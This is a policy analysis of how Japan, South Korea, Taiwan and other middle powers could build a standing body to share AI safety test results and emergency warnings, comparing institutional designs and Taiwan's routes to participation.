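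Taiwan's exclusion from international organisations is a separate problem. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on better terms with Beijing, but China has kept it out since. *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？* (胡, 2026) describes what appear to be internal Chinese diplomatic documents, which suggest that Beijing began lobbying friendly governments weeks before the 2026 assembly. ISO accepts one standards body per country and lists Taiwan as a province of China in its country codes.

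Beijing says it objects to Taiwan's status, whatever the subject of a meeting. A Chinese spokesperson said in November 2026 that Taiwan could attend a regional summit if it respected the one-China principle and established practice, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). The name Taiwan uses also matters. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in 2021 with "Taiwanese" in its name instead of the usual "Taipei", China blocked Lithuanian goods at customs.

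China has put economic pressure on both Japan and South Korea over security disputes. In 2017 it restricted group tours to South Korea and put pressure on a Korean retailer over an American missile defence system. In November 2025 it discouraged travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood after Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China would probably respond with similar measures to a treaty body that had Taiwan as a full member, but probably not to regular contact between engineers, although nobody can be sure what Beijing would tolerate.

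The case for accepting some of this risk is fairly strong. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to 9DASHLINE's *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, so a successful attack on its factories would hurt every other member. Chinese hackers also target Taiwan constantly, so it may see a new technique before Japan or South Korea does.

### The proposal of August 2026 and the lesson of Chip 4

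In August 2026, Taiwan News published a proposal for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to cooperate on AI governance. According to the proposal, each government has a reason to keep its rules light because it wants to become Asia's main AI hub. If each could see the others adopting similar safeguards, stronger rules would put it at less of a competitive disadvantage.

The plan has three parts:

1. An annual working-level dialogue would rotate among Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul, using the semi-official channels that already exist, with support from companies, universities and technical agencies.
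2. Technical working groups would produce a few shared outputs, such as common standards for advanced models and a way to report serious AI incidents across borders.
3. Pairs of members would run joint projects. Japan and Taiwan would extend their technology partnership to AI evaluation, and Japan and South Korea would build on their existing talks. Taiwan and South Korea would begin with unofficial meetings, some of which officials would attend.

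The proposal draws its main lesson from Chip 4, a group that the United States proposed in 2022 to make semiconductor supplies more secure. The planned members were the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It has produced little coordination, which Taiwan News attributes to tensions among the members and pressure from China. Japan and Taiwan have worked together closely on chip investment without a grand label. The proposal therefore recommends choosing narrow tasks and avoiding an ambitious geopolitical label.

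That advice is sensible but may rely too heavily on one case. South Korean chipmakers had large factories and many customers in China, so Seoul had a commercial reason to hold back from Chip 4 whatever it was called. Testing a model for dangerous abilities threatens no such sales, so cooperation on AI safety should be easier. But a modest name would not remove Beijing's objection to official contact with Taipei.

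The timetable is a bigger weakness. With one meeting a year, the average delay between a dangerous discovery and the next meeting would be six months. The cross-border incident reports in the second part would be the most useful product, and they could begin before the dialogue matures. Japan could begin with separate arrangements with Taipei and Seoul, since the link between Taiwan and South Korea is the weakest of the three.

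### Ways of including Taiwan

Taiwan already takes part in some international bodies because their founders found a description other than "state".

China and Taiwan both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members are called "economies". Taiwan has attended as "Chinese Taipei", without its president, since the first leaders' meeting in Seattle in 1993, according to 星島日報's *深圳APEC* (2026). Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026) reports that Stan Shih, the founder of the computer company Acer, represented Taiwan in Shenzhen in November 2026.

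China hosted APEC in 2026, which severely tested the arrangement for Taiwan's participation. Taipei and Beijing held 17 rounds of talks on the issue, according to webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). More than 400 Taiwanese delegates from over 25 ministries and agencies attended meetings during the year, but China barred the economics minister from one in September, citing political reasons. However, the labour minister attended a meeting that month and reported having the same rights as other members, according to Focus Taiwan's *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting* (2026).

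APEC also holds meetings on AI. Digital Watch's *Taiwan deepens AI and digital ties at APEC summit* describes how Taiwan's digital minister discussed AI cooperation with the United States at the August 2025 session in Incheon, South Korea. The forum can therefore bring a Taiwanese minister to South Korea without a diplomatic incident. But China's industry minister chaired the 2026 session in Chengdu, and by his account in Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026), it emphasised computing infrastructure and help for small businesses. Members could not discuss a weakness in Taiwan's power grid there, because China takes part.

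The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any customs territory that runs its own trade policy, and Taiwan joined in 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. WTO membership gives Taiwan legal rights that it can enforce against other members, which APEC membership does not. Singapore and New Zealand have also signed trade agreements with Taiwan under the customs-territory name, so the formula works for binding texts outside the WTO.

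Taiwan had full legal rights to take part in the WTO ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, but withdrew because the host's visa papers described its delegates as coming from "Taiwan, Province of China". The Taiwanese WTO delegation's *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026) accused Cameroon of putting its bilateral policy above its obligations as host. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over national designation* (2026), this was the first such conference since 2001 that Taiwan had declined to attend. Founders of an AI body could avoid the problem by agreeing on the wording of invitations and visas in advance and letting any member attend online.

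A government could take part through a technical agency, so that nobody has to decide the status of the government behind it. Taiwan's computer emergency teams belong to APCERT on this basis. The Egmont Group, which links national units that investigate suspicious payments, is a closer model for confidential work. Its members include the units of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. They exchange sensitive financial information over a secure network, and a recipient needs the sender's consent to pass it on.

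Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, or whichever agency the digital ministry chose, could join an AI body in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* points out that Taiwan's AI law emphasises international cooperation, so the ministry would have some domestic backing. An agency can exchange test results, but it cannot commit the government to closing a network or changing a law.

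**Through the Global Cooperation and Training Framework.** Taiwan and the United States created the framework in 2015 to run workshops in which Taiwanese experts train foreign officials in fields where Taiwan has expertise. Japan and Australia later became partners. In 2026 it held a workshop on cyber resilience in Taipei, and the Canadian Trade Office there planned another on foreign manipulation of information, with simulated events. *GCTF aims to raise foreign manipulation awareness* (Huang and Chung, 2026) reports that the organisers hoped for participants from 20 member countries. It names Japan, Australia, Britain and the United States but not South Korea.

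The framework could host a joint exercise on AI risk almost immediately, and the officials who attended would know whom to contact afterwards. But its workshops last only a few days and do not oblige anyone to respond when contacted later.

Non-governmental institutes, such as universities, foundations and industry groups, can meet whoever they like. A Taiwanese foundation worked on global health and youth training around the 2026 World Health Assembly (CNA, *民團分享WHA交流成果 盼打造青年參與國際新路徑*, 2026), which Taiwan's government could not attend. A Taiwan–Japan AI forum in July 2026 brought together officials, companies and researchers, but its subjects were applications, chips and manufacturing (Chuang, *Taiwan-Japan AI tech forum seeks closer partnerships*, 2026).

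A private institute can sign an ordinary contract to keep a test result secret, so one in Taipei could test a model jointly with one in Osaka without either government signing anything. But neither institute would have access to classified information or authority over a bank or hospital.

| Route | What Taiwan gains | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Seats for ministers and officials | Anything secret from China; protection from an unfriendly host |
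| Customs territory | Enforceable rights and binding agreements | Matters outside trade, unless members adapt the formula |
| Technical agency | Direct exchange of sensitive results | Commitments by the government as a whole |
| Training framework | Exercises and personal contacts | A permanent duty to share |
| Non-governmental institute | Joint research and private testing | Classified information and official powers |

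The technical agency is the best route for sharing test results and warnings. Taiwan can use several routes at once, so members could also hold workshops under the training framework.

### Australia, Singapore, India, Canada and the United Kingdom

Britain would add most to the body's technical ability. Singapore and Australia also have experienced testers. Canada has done less testing, but it has pressed hardest for a permanent body and already works with Taiwan through its office in Taipei. All four belong to the International Network, so their testers know their Japanese and South Korean counterparts.

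India offers an enormous market, many software engineers and influence among poorer countries, but it is outside the network. Japan's agreement with India protects only military secrets, while its agreements with Australia and Britain are broader. India could join work on DNA orders, where reach matters most, before it received details of software flaws.

Singapore might prefer a less visible role if Taiwan joined, because it tries hard to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. But it has kept its trade agreement with Taiwan for over a decade, which suggests that careful wording would be enough to address this concern.

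Australia, Japan and South Korea have already discussed three-way cooperation. In June 2024, about 50 people from their governments, universities and companies met at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, in an unofficial format that allowed officials to speak freely. The centre's summary, *Seizing the moment*, records general optimism and repeated advice to start small, with informal coordination in less sensitive fields. Some participants wanted formal institutions eventually, because these would "compel" Japan and South Korea to meet even when relations between them were bad.

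They also saw obstacles. China might regard the group as the start of an "Asian NATO" and restrict imports from its members, and the three governments disagreed on how much of that risk to accept. Relations between Tokyo and Seoul could worsen suddenly. Diplomats had little time for another forum.

The meeting, which was not about AI, is good evidence that specialists are interested but weaker evidence that governments are committed, since people who attend such an event are likely to favour its subject. Wilkins (2025), in *Middle Power Minilateralism*, thinks cooperation would be easier on AI than on military deterrence, partly because AI has commercial uses. Wilkins expects an informal group to be cheap and unlikely to provoke Beijing, and a formal one to achieve far more. Either would need a task that the members' alliances with the United States could not do better. One such task might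 be explaining a sudden American restriction on an AI model.

### The United States: access against dependence

The US government can see the leading American models before release, so its membership would give a standing body information that no combination of middle powers can produce. Washington could also decide in advance which technical details American companies may send abroad, so that export law would not delay a warning. American agencies would also be more likely to follow procedures they had helped to write. Without the United States, the body might spend its time testing models that had already been released while the main danger came from an unreleased model in a California laboratory.

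America's allies also have reason to worry about offending Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, from the State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. Under the draft, membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. China's new AI organisation was the immediate target, but the wording could cover a group of allies. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. Brookings thinks Washington might respond to an independent effort by placing conditions on chip licences or cloud services, or by applying pressure through security ties.

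The same letter is a reason to keep some independence. If the United States belonged to the body, it could delay a warning that embarrassed an American company or revealed a disagreement within the US government. The members' most urgent question in June 2026 was about an American decision, and a body in which Washington had a veto might have been unable to discuss it. Middle powers might also rely on American results and neglect their own testers.

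Taiwan has a further reason for caution. *APEC Trilateral Summit* (Hioe 2026) describes Taiwanese fears that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping might bargain over the island without consulting it. Their November meeting with Vladimir Putin produced no such deal, but Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. If Taiwan's place in an AI body depended on American sponsorship, the two leaders could bargain over that too.

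On balance, the United States should be a permanent partner with its own contact point and agreed rules for exchanging results, but without a veto over what members tell each other. Washington may reject this as unequal. Members would then have to rely on agreements with the companies, which would be worse but still workable.

### A separate channel to China

China's developers publish some of the most capable open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A dangerous model has to be stopped before publication, and only the developer or the Chinese government can do that. A pathogen or a runaway AI agent could harm China as badly as its neighbours. Rivals have agreed to warn each other about shared dangers before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, without having to reveal how their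 weapons worked.

The argument against such a channel is that useful AI warnings often help attackers too. If Japan explained how a model had broken into a network, Chinese intelligence would learn the technique and which Japanese systems were exposed to it. Telling only a Chinese company would not help, because Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. China could also use its place in the channel to question Taiwan's participation in the main body.

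Full Chinese membership is therefore a poor idea, and Beijing already has its own organization. It launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding signatories, according to TechNews' *中國成立世界人工智慧合作組織，29 國簽署參與* (2026). A narrow channel for notices could still work. Each notice would give the model, the kind of harm and the action requested, but omit the method and the names of vulnerable systems. Japan or South Korea could send notices through the secretariat they share with China in Seoul or through ordinary embassy contacts.

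Taiwan could not count on using this channel, because China refuses to talk to President Lai Ching-te. Lower-level officials can still negotiate when both sides need a practical result, as the 17 rounds of APEC talks show, but those talks began two years before the summit. Taiwan would have to ask a partner to pass on an urgent warning.

### Sharing a dangerous result on the day

If Japan's AI Safety Institute found that a model could take over a well-defended company network, a Japanese official could telephone a trusted colleague abroad that day, but no published agreement currently gives any foreign partner a right to the result.

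What the institute could share would depend heavily on the model. The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission and owns the result. For an unreleased American model, the institute's agreement with the developer and American export law may both restrict sharing. The table assumes that the members have already signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Candidate membership | Result from an open-weight model | Result from an unreleased American model |
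|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | All three, the same day | Only if the developer and US law allow it; the three may have no such result to share |
| Those three with Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore, Taiwan joining through an agency | All seven, with other testers able to check it | More likely to exist, because Britain tests before release, but the same permissions apply |
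| Those seven and the United States | All eight | Possible at once if Washington has agreed to rules in advance; otherwise it waits for a decision there |

If only the three democracies belonged, they could be alerted quickly and few people would hold the secret. But they would have few testers to confirm a surprising result, and Beijing could concentrate its pressure on two governments. Leaks are also a concern, since Chinese intelligence works hard to recruit Taiwanese officials. Letting only a few named people in each country see the full method would reduce that risk.

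A seven-member body would be better for dealing with open-weight models. Testers in London, Ottawa and Singapore work at different hours, so one of them could start repeating a test while it was night in Tokyo. Having more governments involved would also make it harder to punish Japan or South Korea for working with a Taiwanese agency. The main complication is that Britain, Canada and Australia share intelligence closely with the United States and normally need its consent to pass on what they receive from it. Members would have to keep their own test results separate from American intelligence, because including even one sentence of that intelligence could delay an entire warning.

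Adding the United States would help most with unreleased models. Its published assessments suggest that it would readily share bad news about Chinese models, but it would probably be slower to share bad news about American ones. The seven should therefore be able to send their own warnings without waiting for the United States.

China would get the short notice at most. The notice would matter most if a Chinese developer had started selling access to the model but had not yet published the weights, because a message to Beijing that day might still stop their release.

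## Forms a standing body could take

A standing body could take at least five forms, and governments already run an example of each. They range from an agreement between two testing institutes, the lightest, to a treaty organisation whose inspectors may enter a laboratory, like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In between are an informal club, a small secretariat, and a shared research centre like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

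| Design and precedent | Legal basis | Decision rule | Staff and cost | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between institutes: Canada and the United Kingdom | Ministers' joint statements, not binding | Both sides must agree | The institutes' own people and budgets | Months |
| Informal club: the Australia Group | Political promises only | Consensus | Members' own officials; Australia provides the chair and secretariat | About a year |
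| Small secretariat: China, Japan and South Korea | A short treaty | Consensus, under the foreign ministers | 35 people, about $3.7 million a year | 16 months from first memorandum to opening |
| Shared research centre: CERN | Treaty | One vote per member state, usually by majority | About 2,600 staff, over 1 billion Swiss francs a year | Four years to found, seven to the first accelerator |
| Treaty body with inspectors: OPCW | Treaty | Two-thirds majority on matters of substance | About 500 staff, roughly €80 million a year | Some twelve years of negotiation, then four more before the treaty took effect |

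### An agreement between two institutes

Canada and the United Kingdom announced a partnership between their AI safety institutes in May 2024, six months before Canada's institute existed. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the ministers promised staff exchanges, shared computing and joint research. Britain's institute would also let joint projects use its priority access to a national computing facility.

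Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security in London on 13 October 2026. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists three priorities. The two governments will work on security standards that both countries can recognise. They will share more information, and send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their specialists will regularly discuss frontier models, new risks and test methods.

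The announcement mentions no joint staff, budget or emergency contact. In 2024 the ministers said they would put measures in place for secondments, but in 2026 they were still "exploring staff exchanges", so progress on secondments has probably been slow. Canada has, however, pledged $1 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds safety research, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

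The partners have very unequal resources. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Canada gave its institute C$50 million for its first five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes an office inside the industry ministry that handles policy and foreign contacts, while outside research institutes do much of the science. A small institute gains a lot from a larger partner, but Canada has few testers of its own to use if the British ones are busy.

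Agreements like this are quick to make. Australia signed one with Britain in May 2026 while it was still setting up its own institute (Australian Government, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026), and it has a similar one with Canada. Three bilateral agreements therefore already connect three likely members of a wider body. Britain seems open to more. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that it would work with other "middle powers" on AI security, and that many countries had become interested after its institute tested Claude Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

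Japan's and South Korea's institutes could sign a similar agreement within months. It would suit joint tests, shared settings and records, and checks on safeguards in each other's languages. Because the institutes could not copy the Five Eyes channel, they would need their own rules for secret results, especially on biology. Neither institute can require a power company to install a patch or a DNA supplier to refuse an order.

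### An informal club

A club can do more because its members are governments. The Australia Group has kept common export lists for four decades without a treaty, and the high-level group that G7 ministers are considering would also be a club. Members of an AI club could agree to set a common deadline for repairs, accept each other's test results, and spend public research money only with DNA suppliers that screen orders. Each government would then carry out these decisions under its own law.

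Consensus reassures small members that nobody will outvote them, but it lets any member block a decision. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a club of states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used the consensus rule to hold up additions to the club's control lists. An AI club should therefore use consensus for its rules but let any member send a warning without the others' agreement.

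Export-control clubs have other problems that an AI club might inherit. *Reforming export control regimes* argues that governments designed them for physical goods and slower innovation, so they struggle with fast-changing technology that people can copy. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that states endanger these clubs when they use export controls unilaterally and coercively. The American order of June 2026 was a unilateral control that applied to nationals of every other member of the Australia Group. An AI club that included the United States would have to survive further orders of this kind.

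### A small secretariat

The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, which South Korea hosts for itself, China and Japan, shows that a permanent office can start small. A memorandum of May 2010 planned for "a few staff members" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2010). The founding treaty followed that December. It has only fifteen articles, and under it South Korea provides the building (*Agreement on the Establishment of the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat*, 2010).

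The treaty protects the secretariat's premises and papers from search and lets it send sealed diplomatic bags. These protections, which an informal club lacks, would matter for an office that held unpublished test results. But the treaty gives the staff very little freedom. The secretary-general and two deputies decide by consensus, must consult the three governments on important matters, and borrow their professional staff from those governments.

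An AI secretariat would need different terms. Its duty officers would have to be free to pass on a warning without asking a minister, and it would have to hire its own technical staff. The Seoul office's total spending is about $106,000 a year per staff member. At twice that rate, a staff of twenty would cost about $4.2 million a year, around a twentieth of the British institute's budget. Keeping one desk staffed at all hours would take at least five of the twenty, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays.

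This office could collect incident reports, keep the list of refused DNA orders, organise exercises and make sure members reviewed their thresholds on time. It would have no laboratory, so the institutes would still do the testing. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty of this kind, for the same reasons that keep it out of other bodies. Agencies rather than governments could found the office, but its papers might then lose diplomatic protection.

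Governments should decide how to staff a standing body when they create it. In May 2025, American, Japanese and South Korean officials discussed expanding the role of their secretariat, which had no staff, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Trilateral Secretariat Meeting Held in Washington*, but more than a year later they still had not announced any.

### A shared centre modelled on CERN

The best-known proposal for middle powers to pool computing and talent is meant for building AI models rather than guarding against them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, and Kyung Ryul Park of KAIST, a South Korean university.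 KAIST publicised the plan in January 2026, and press reports named South Korea, Canada, Britain, Germany and Singapore as possible members, though the plan leaves membership to the founders.

Its case rests on a few figures:

- The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Counted in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, the United States had about 1,079,000 in October 2025, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000 between them.
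- The most expensive training run would cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for it would cost $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028.
- Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Members would train a model together, and each would run it in its own country. Sharing makes sense because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares this to writing a book once and then printing copies wherever there are readers.

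The plan has five parts. A few core sites would bring researchers together, while other work would remain spread among the members. Countries would contribute money, computing, data or people and receive rights to the models in return, perhaps in proportion to their contributions, much as CERN's members pay in proportion to their means. The partnership would commit to responsible development, partly to attract researchers who dislike secretive companies. Appointed managers would make decisions quickly, with governments overseeing them. The researchers would rely on new methods because they could not outspend American companies.

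Some of the figures are uncertain. The 87 researchers include people born outside the United States who now work there, and nobody knows how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method behind their cost projections has significant limitations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a similar pool led by the United States, puts the cost of a cluster at about ten times that of a training run, whereas the Blueprint's figures imply a ratio of three to six. Even on the lower estimate, a leading cluster in 2028 would cost more than ten years of CERN's entire budget. It would also run on American-designed chips, so the members would be replacing one dependence with a dependence on American chip designers.

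Events since then have supported half of the argument. The June withdrawal was the kind of cut-off that Abecassis and colleagues feared. But they also expected governments to stop companies from publishing the most capable open-weight models, and Chinese companies have so far kept publishing them.

The project would leave a gap in managing advanced AI risk, because members could inspect their own model closely but would learn nothing new about anyone else's. They would also have created one more frontier developer, whose model could leak or misbehave like any other. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) avoids that problem by proposing a single international laboratory as the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. This would require every government, including the American and Chinese ones, to shut down its own companies' advanced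 AI development.

A shared testing centre would be far cheaper. With secure rooms and modest computing power, it could run tests like Japan's evaluation of GLM-5.3 for all its members and repeat large trials of biological uplift. Canada and Britain already share some computing for safety research, so work on a centre could begin without a new treaty.

### A treaty organisation with inspectors

Researchers had been drafting treaties for about three years when the Call for Control raised the idea of a new international institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals would regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only an international laboratory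 could train models, and a few add another, above which nobody could.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the lowest cap and would have governments meet in Geneva every year to revise it. Article 8 would also set up an international hotline for AI emergencies, which governments could create now without agreeing on a cap.

Scholefield and colleagues would build their treaty around the existing AI safety institutes. Developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes could jointly order a pause. This version is closest to what Japan and South Korea already have. But the Japanese and South Korean institutes cannot stop a release even at home, and under this treaty they would need authority over laboratories in California and Hangzhou. The tests may also be inadequate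 for deciding whether to order a pause, since Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI much more intelligent than people, possibly for decades.

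1. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in South Korean law.
2. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval in advance, and inspectors would watch it.
3. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
4. Governments would ban research that advanced AI towards superintelligence.
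5. Members could punish violators with sanctions. As a last resort, MIRI's *Summary* says, states could mount narrow cyber or military operations against a facility.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run all this. The two countries would pay for the organisation, appoint its director-general and each hold a veto. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Inspectors representing each country would have to sign before any training run in the second category could start, so a South Korean company would need both American and Chinese signatures. South Korea might be allowed to join some discussions, with access to secret information but no vote.

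Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so an agreement without either of them would not stop it. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before developers in other countries caught up. They think the two together could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join. They also want few governments involved, because the rules would have to change quickly. A middle power can most easily dispute this last reason, since two rivals with vetoes may act more slowly than ten friendly states without vetoes.

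The veto also weakens inspections. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. In the MIRI draft, the council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either power could apparently refuse one on its own soil. Both would rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies instead. No member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so even its stronger rule is untested.

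Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan open its chip factories to international inspectors, using an arrangement that already works for nuclear material. Taiwan is outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement with the inspecting agency and the United States. A similar agreement for chip factories would not require anyone to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

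Middle powers could also try to start a treaty without the two superpowers. Under one design, the treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The signatories would then use trade restrictions to press other countries to join.

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their agreement today, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. An inspectorate would be the right body to check whether developers guard their models' weights or whether DNA suppliers screen orders. It would be poorly suited to maintaining fast-changing hacking tests and could do little about an open-weight model after its release.

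### A hypothetical emergency on a Friday night

Suppose it is 21:00 on a winter Friday in Seoul. A foreign developer published a new model's weights that morning, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute has just watched the model break into a simulated, well-defended company network without help. It is also 21:00 in Tokyo, 20:00 in Taipei, noon in London, and 07:00 in Ottawa and Washington. Governments can still check the result, warn operators and ask websites to stop hosting the files.

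The table gives estimated times for the news to travel under today's arrangements, under a club whose members have already agreed on contacts and secrecy, and under a secretariat with the same agreement and a duty officer. The estimates assume that repeating the test takes about 15 hours, the time GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy.

| Time in Seoul | Today | Club | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
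| Friday 21:00 | The institute calls the science ministry and KrCERT/CC, the national response team | The same calls, and a notice to every member's contact | The same calls, and one to the duty officer |
| 22:00 | KrCERT/CC starts warning Korean operators; the institute looks for someone who can approve telling foreigners | London starts repeating the test; some members have not answered | London starts repeating the test; the duty officer is ringing those who have not answered |
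| Midnight | With luck, a tester gets permission and rings an acquaintance in London | Most members' cyber agencies have an unconfirmed warning | All of them have it |
| Saturday 02:00 | London's offices close, perhaps with a test running | London's offices close; someone in Seoul has to find a tester to take over | Ottawa takes over, as the duty officer has arranged |
| Saturday 14:00 | Any British result may be waiting for someone to read it | A result is ready, and each member writes its own advice | Members receive the result and one list of urgent repairs |
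| Monday 09:00 | Foreign ministries open and formal notices go out | Members start agreeing on a public statement | Members start agreeing on a public statement |

Today South Korea would lose most of its time getting permission, even though it has plenty of contacts. KrCERT/CC could reach its Japanese and Taiwanese counterparts within the hour through the regional association of response teams, but those teams could not judge whether a claim about a model was true. The specialists who could work in the other testing institutes, which have no duty to answer at night. South Korea also could not call a G7 meeting. Officials in Washington and Ottawa could use the full working day ahead of them, but only if somebody in Seoul felt free to call.

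A club would save those hours because its members would have given permission in advance. But nobody would have the job of following up with people, so the Korean testers would have to answer questions from half a dozen governments while still checking whether their own result was sound.

A duty officer would take over that work from them and keep the test moving from one time zone to the next. But the extra link could also cause delays. If the office had to consult governments on important matters, as the existing secretariat in Seoul must, a warning could still wait until Monday. The simplest precaution is to let the Korean institute call London directly and tell the duty officer afterwards.

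The first warning might also be wrong, because a set-up fault like the one behind Japan's first GLM-5.3 score could make a harmless model look dangerous. Members would have to send the notice marked as unconfirmed and be ready to withdraw it on Saturday afternoon. If they waited for confirmation, an attacker could break into a company's network before the notice went out. An attacker who started at 21:00 and did as well as GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would typically be inside soon after noon on Saturday, and at the earliest shortly after 02:00.

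None of these arrangements would get a warning everywhere before the fastest attacker could act. But a Japanese power company that received an unconfirmed warning at midnight could disconnect systems it did not need and put someone on watch, whereas today it might not hear until Monday. The secretariat's speed advantage over the club would be much smaller if the institute made its discovery at 10:00 on a Tuesday, because officials in Tokyo and Taipei would be at work and Seoul could reach them without a duty officer, although it would be 01:00 in London.

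## The case for a standing body and the objections to it

The case for a standing body rests on four claims:

1. Advanced AI risks reach Japan, South Korea and Taiwan faster than occasional meetings can respond.
2. No existing arrangement covers the need.
3. Together, these three and other middle powers have something that developers and great powers want.
4. A permanent body would make better use of it than ad hoc cooperation.

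Members could warn each other about open-weight models even if the third claim were false, because they can test those models themselves. But they need influence to get what others control: early notice of an unreleased model, access for defenders, and an explanation when Washington cuts off that access.

### Whether the risks arrive too fast for occasional meetings

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that frontier AI can harm a country that has not adopted it, once the technology reaches the country's rivals or criminals. Protection tends to arrive later. By late May 2026, according to Leicht, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. He expects similar delays with future models.

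But the timing of much of the risk is fairly predictable. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber attack capability by a few months, so officials who met every quarter could plan for most of them. Ministers can also act quickly when they want to, as Katayama showed by reaching a deal on Mythos in three weeks.

But the timetable covers only the gradual spread of abilities. A new way around a model's safeguards, the theft of its weights or an export order can come without notice, and three weeks is far too long to wait in any of those cases. The claim is therefore strong for sudden events but fairly weak for gradual ones. This points to a body with quarterly planning meetings and someone on call, rather than constant meetings of ministers.

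Officials could check this claim by recording, for each serious event since April 2026, when the first government knew, when Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei knew, and what those three would have done had they known as early as the first. If knowing earlier would rarely have changed anything, the claim is false. The two weeks between GPT-6.2 Astra's release and Britain's publication of its test results are an obvious place to start.

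### Duplication of the G7 and the International Network

A new body would compete for the same few testers with other efforts already proposed or under way. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) calls for cross-border teams of experts to respond to AI emergencies. It argues that the International Network is the best home for them and leaves a formal international organisation for later. Europe is also building its own channels. The European Commission's action plan of July 2026 aims to strengthen testing and arrange secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, which treats transatlantic talks as a foundation for a global coalition.

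This is a good objection to a separate organisation, but the functions would still be missing, and Taiwan would still be outside both groups. Most of the gap would close if the network's members agreed to a duty to notify each other, kept contacts available at night, and found a way for Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center to take part. Because the American center is a member, the other members would still need somewhere else to discuss American decisions.

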